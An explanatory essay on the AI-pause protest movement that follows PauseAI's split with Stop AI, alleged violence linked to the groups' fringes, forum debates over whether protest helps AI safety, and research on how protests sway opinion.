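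Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took the other side of the argument. Kirchner's No AGI group had joined the February protest, and Reichstadter, who met him through PauseAI, came to San Francisco in 2024. According to UnHerd, they bonded over the idea of using civil resistance to draw attention to the danger. In 2022, Reichstadter had chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He believed AI systems could become powerful enough "to control the world", and anyone who expects that soon would think the publicity worth a night in jail. Lawful protest had drawn little publicity by then, and only a dozen people protested outside OpenAI on the day of a major launch.

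Elmore favored staying within the law partly because she wanted to win over the general public. She told Fortune that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates the group with extreme views. She also objected on principle to breaking the law, describing her work as "democratic change through democratic means".

The argument ended in a split. Elmore said of Kirchner and Reichstadter, "I kicked them out," explaining that they had pushed for illegal civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media and calls it the most radical of the groups. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI, as Kirchner did in February, so it differs from PauseAI in its goal as well as its tactics.

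### Stop AI, the lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

Some members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, a tactic PauseAI had refused to use, and police arrested them. The blockades got the group noticed. In November 2025, someone from the members' defence team walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena in connection with their trial, which made national headlines.

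UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group has since said that it removed both founders that year. In November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner disappeared soon afterwards. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI had also alerted OpenAI and the police, fearing that he might attack. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

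Reporters questioned PauseAI in April 2026 after someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member, but he had posted in both groups' online spaces.

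PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore told Fortune that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, that he had never held an official role, and that she felt smeared by the connection. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

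By these accounts, which come from the groups themselves, he was a minor presence in both. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of both groups, thinks their message matters more than his membership. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence but argues that telling young, anxious people that extinction is imminent can still radicalise some of them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating people who want regulation or a pause as violent extremists. He thought ignoring their concerns could itself cause resentment, and gave the example of the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines.

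Elmore had publicly opposed lawbreaking well before anyone was hurt, when she expelled the two founders. PauseAI still became part of the story, partly because the two groups have such similar names, and partly because PauseAI can choose its organisers but lets anyone join its public server. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, since it gives people "something other than violence to do". The groups' accounts of the suspect fit her view about as well as they fit Weiss-Blatt's. He had spent time around people who warned of extinction, and he went quiet on Stop AI's forum after learning that he could not talk about violence there.

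## The argument on X over whether protest helps AI safety

The people who quarrelled over sit-ins agreed that protest was worth doing, but others doubted that PauseAI should be protesting at all. The fullest record of that argument on X is the early 2024 Space in which Elmore took questions from her host, Michaël Trazzi, and a few listeners. Safety researchers developed most of the other arguments on the EA Forum and LessWrong, often months after the protests.

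Some critics didn't want a pause in the first place. In November 2024, Eevee started an EA Forum thread for objections, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024). Matthew Barnett replied that AI would mostly do good, so every year of delay would lead to deaths. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but might campaign for one that cut it by 10 points. Because he objected to the policy, no change of tactics would have won him over. PauseAI had more to learn from people who shared its fears but thought the protests were a mistake.

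### Small crowds

In the same thread, Marcus Abramovitch wrote that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" made AI safety look less serious, and that the group's protesters called Altman and Amodei evil. Asked for evidence, he linked to a video of people chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "reckless". Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody in the video called anyone evil. Abramovitch conceded he might have misremembered, but maintained he was "directionally correct". Ben West thought "reckless" was pretty tame for a protest chant, which seems fair.

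Matrice Jacobine had a better objection, which was that people worried about AI can't point to a scientific consensus as climate protesters can, so copying the climate movement now was like staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. Greg Colbourn said a closer match would be the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate about warming. Elmore joined the thread in May 2025 to ask how people thought a consensus came about, saying that acting as if the issue matters is part of how one forms.

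Jacobine also said that the public mocked the idea of imminent superintelligence, based mainly on social media reactions to news of PauseAI's protests. But the LessWrong post *Explaining the Joke*, by someone who had joined two of the protests, reports only friendly onlookers, apart from the occasional "good luck with that!" Neither is a good sample of public opinion, because people who post about a protest tend to have strong feelings about it, and people who dislike a protest they see on the street mostly walk past.

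Elmore defended small protests on the grounds that they could grow into something larger. In the Space, she said that all her organising had started small. People at other organisations kept advising her to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident alarming enough to make the public protest unprompted. She replied that lasting movements rarely start that way, because somebody has usually built the network beforehand. She also feared that the first serious accident might be too destructive to recover from.

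She later went further on LessWrong, saying that small protests were the only way to get big ones. A commenter who had joined German protests over internet freedom and a railway station remembered both as large almost from the start, after heavy media coverage. Someone else pointed out that the station protests drew on a long history of environmental campaigning in the region, and thought an existing group would be very valuable if some incident made the public care about AI. The first commenter agreed that big protests need the right cultural conditions, but doubted that starting small ones early added much, and thought that a movement that doesn't grow for many months seldom takes off. Elmore said attendance in San Francisco was steady at 25 to 40.

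### Friends in the laboratories

A commenter on an early EA Forum question, *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, warned that pickets could turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work. The commenter described a "unilateralist's curse": if many people separately consider a risky act and most decide against it, the few who are most optimistic may go ahead anyway, and everyone bears the consequences. When asked about protests against oil companies, the commenter said the concern applied less because experts already agree that carbon emissions are harmful, and there have been so many climate protests that one more is unlikely to shape how people see the cause.

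Elmore heard a similar complaint in private. She told The Inside View that people had asked her to be less confrontational because another organisation needed good relations with the AI labs. She said many of them didn't disagree with her about a pause.

Elmore thought those relations were the problem. In her view, the companies had hired the people who worried about AI and got them onto "team OpenAI". These people then came to believe that safety research meant building a more capable model and testing it, which she found suspiciously convenient for their employers. Trazzi asked whether anyone had ever made progress on safety without also making AI more capable, since research had sped up once there were large language models to study. Elmore wasn't sure the field had made the progress it needed either way, and said purely theoretical work had never received serious funding.

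Other people in the field shared some of her concern. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collected interviews with 17 experts from between March 2023 and February 2024. Three of them thought the field was too cosy with the leading companies. Some also thought that parts of the movement pushed overly extreme views, and worried that PauseAI would put people off if it leaned further into protest. Ben Cottier complained that low-quality debate, especially on Twitter, was polarising the issue. Elmore was one of the 17, so the interviews aren't wholly independent support for her.

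By June 2025 Holly Elmore was angrier, and wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her running thread on the EA Forum, that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem" and that its members were afraid to go against AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had struggled with this himself while working at OpenAI, agreed, and said that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. Chris Leong also saw a lack of courage, but thought that shouting at people seldom works unless someone has sketched a realistic path for them to take.

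Kokotajlo's testimony is good evidence that working at a laboratory changes what people are willing to say, but it doesn't show that a protest outside makes them more likely to speak out. The critics had no better evidence, since none of them named a researcher who had lost access or influence because of a PauseAI protest.

### When to ask

Carl Shulman, a researcher well known in effective altruism for his work on AI risk, argued that a pause would do more good later, when AI was more dangerous. He thought an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the willingness to pause again, and that asking politicians for an early pause would take a lot of political capital for little benefit.

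When a forum user called Denkenberger cited Shulman in 2025, Elmore objected that Shulman had told her he only meant unilateral pauses. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman at length. Shulman had said that he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, but his point about political capital was more general. Another user in the thread said that society might get only one shot at a pause. Elmore called this "asinine" because she expected a pause to become more popular as more people heard of the idea.

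She had already argued in the Space against what Scott Alexander called a "surgical pause", one timed for the moment when it would help most. She compared it to braking just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is. Trazzi pointed out that campaigning in 2023, after ChatGPT, had been far more efficient than it would have been in 2019, and that the same might be true of waiting another two years. Elmore thought that trying to pick the moment was doomed, and gave several reasons to start early:

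- Governments are slow, so campaigners have to ask well before they need the answer.
- People grow attached to AI. Some users of the companion app Replika had already "lost their partners" after an update, and she expected people who relied on AI to be less willing to limit it.
- Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If a pause began just short of the danger line, someone could gather enough spare hardware to cross it.

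Elmore called the third point, about algorithms, the most serious technical objection to a pause. Critics add that chips and methods would accumulate during a pause, so the first model trained afterwards could be a sudden leap in capability. Elmore answered that chipmakers would produce far fewer advanced chips if their biggest customers couldn't use them for training. Her answer addresses the hardware better than the algorithms, which she accepted would keep improving.

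She and Shulman were partly talking about different audiences. An adviser who gets one meeting with a minister can waste it on a hopeless request. A protester is trying to make the request sound less hopeless to the public, which usually takes repetition. Each side can cite the 2023 open letter. Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed, so opponents could call the letter a false alarm, but PauseAI took its name from it.

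### Allies with other complaints

Before the October 2023 protest, Rob Miles told Elmore why he was uneasy about campaigning on several worries at once. If a campaigner makes one strong claim, opponents have to answer it or ignore it, but if the campaigner makes three, opponents can "respond just to whichever thing is the weakest, and appear to win". Miles likes most technology and thinks AGI is an exception. He told jacobjacob and Elmore that he wished there were a separate group of proud Luddites so that he could argue with them in public. There were so few campaigners that one group had to cover all these positions.

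Elmore replied that a broad message is less detailed but not false. She also cares about job losses for their own sake, which she said many people in technology couldn't believe. When talking to strangers, she rarely relied on the risk of extinction. She asked what happens if companies build something more intelligent than people and can't control it, and she found that most people understood this at once.

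Jacobine thought alliances could lead to the wrong policies. Artists might want tighter copyright rules, for example, which would do nothing about extinction and could hurt small independent research groups that depend on open data, while large companies could pay for licences. Colbourn said that a pause would help every cause opposed to AI. Jacobine disagreed, because a ban on training the largest models wouldn't affect image generators. Jacobine was right about PauseAI's own proposal, which exempts narrow systems. But yanni kyriacos had met the leader of Australia's association of voice actors and found that they agreed on many things, including the need for a national AI safety institute. An alliance like that doesn't require PauseAI to adopt the actors' views on copyright.

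In spring 2024, a commenter called Rudolf made a broader case against mass movements under Joseph Miller's EA Forum post about why Miller had joined PauseAI. Rudolf argued that protest works best against simple injustices and much worse on technical questions. He said that environmentalists had the science on their side and still harmed their own goals by opposing nuclear power. Miller called this "probably the best argument against PauseAI". He offered the abolitionists and the suffragettes as counterexamples, and said that a group with its policy in its name would find it harder to drift.

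The name helps, but people at a protest can still talk about other things. One person who attended a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in early 2024 thought that the best speaker by far was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians, and that she spoke more passionately than anyone there who was worried about extinction.

### Stigma

Near the end of the Space, Elmore raised an idea for influencing OpenAI's staff. She said turnout had plateaued and she was looking for ways to make a small crowd effective. Targeting OpenAI's recruitment seemed promising because she knew people there who, she believed, would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma. At the time, they had high pay, interesting work and a public that thought they were heroes. She thought that if protesters could reduce that admiration, a few undecided people might go elsewhere, and that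 even one person standing outside the office for long enough might help.

Trazzi doubted that protest would help. The whole world was watching OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman, and as far as he could tell, the employees had only become more convinced that the safety-minded board was holding them back. He thought a picket might just make them angrier. Elmore thought the reaction on Twitter had hurt some of the employees, because they wanted to be the good guys.

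Trazzi also compared Twitter to the crowds that marched behind Gandhi. He said that if everyone on Twitter was mocking the protesters, the staff might "still feel they're winning".

Elmore largely accepted this, because PauseAI mainly aimed to reach people outside technology. She said the stigma might have to come from her own community, AI safety, but many of its leaders worked at the companies. The plan's main weakness is that the people whose disapproval would hurt most were the least likely to express it.

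Kokotajlo's later comments support Elmore's belief that status matters inside a laboratory, though he was describing the opinion of colleagues. Trazzi's example is also inconclusive, because employees had other reasons to back Altman in 2023. Elmore could see why safety staff might sign the letter supporting him, since they would want to be at Microsoft too if everyone else moved there. Testing whether stigma works would require knowing how many people turned down jobs at OpenAI and why, and neither Elmore nor Trazzi had figures.

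### Research on other protests

Some of these claims can be compared with research on larger movements. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. It is usually hard to tell whether a big protest changes opinion or only reflects it, so they compared places where rain kept people at home that day with places that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry places had stronger local Tea Party groups afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. The researchers estimated that each extra protester added between seven and fourteen Republican votes.

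This supports Elmore's view that an early rally can build an organisation. But hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and they had a major party to vote for. The study measures the effect of making such rallies bigger, not the effect of holding a 25-person protest instead of none.

The second study concerns the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of about 1,400 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise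 more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The rise was small, and the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison because everyone in Britain had lived through the same week.

Elmore had predicted this effect in the Space. She wanted PauseAI to avoid disruption, but could imagine another group performing stunts. People used to tell her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't with PETA, an animal rights group known for shocking publicity. She thought PETA had shifted these people's views without their noticing. By that logic, Stop AI's blockades should have made PauseAI look reasonable. But Stop AI lacked Just Stop Oil's fame, and reporters who did take an interest in it did so partly because of alleged violence, which brought suspicion on PauseAI too.

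European campaigns against genetically modified crops are a closer match in size. Small groups won a lot of press attention with stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to occupy the offices of the seed company Monsanto. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, and the EU stopped approving new modified crops for several years.

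The European campaign against genetically modified crops shows that a campaign can succeed without huge crowds, but it had a lot of help. Mad cow disease had just frightened Europeans about their food, Green parties were in several governments, and each country could ban a crop on its own. PauseAI had few political allies in 2024 and needed a treaty that included rival powers.

### From dozens to hundreds

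PauseAI's London protests grew from about 20 people in May 2024 to a few dozen in summer 2025 and about 300 in February 2026, at a march that began outside OpenAI's office. The march's co-organiser, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly. One marcher also estimated 300 in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. The marchers wanted Altman and Amodei to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle, much as PauseAI had asked companies to do before the Seoul summit.

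Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, saw the march as proof that small protests lead to larger ones. He told Transformer that the "tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this". PauseAI's leadership made a similar case to possible funders in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a post by da Rui and Fournes. They called the march the largest AI safety protest to date and said the group had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. They also argued, as Elmore had in the Space, that an organisation has to exist before an event suddenly makes people care.

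The London march is evidence against the LessWrong commenter's view that flat movements seldom take off. But PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a newer group concerned mainly with the harm AI already does. Miller had described the event beforehand as the first coalition protest between different AI activist groups. He noted that most people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings once they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. The jump in attendance came with the coalition, after more than two years of small protests by PauseAI. Those years helped by giving Pull the Plug an experienced partner, but they can't explain the jump by themselves.

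Evidence from San Francisco further weakens the case for giving the early protests most of the credit. Elmore had been organising there since 2023, so if repeated small protests were enough, their effect should have been visible there. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". That range runs from no larger than PauseAI's usual turnout in the city to several times larger.
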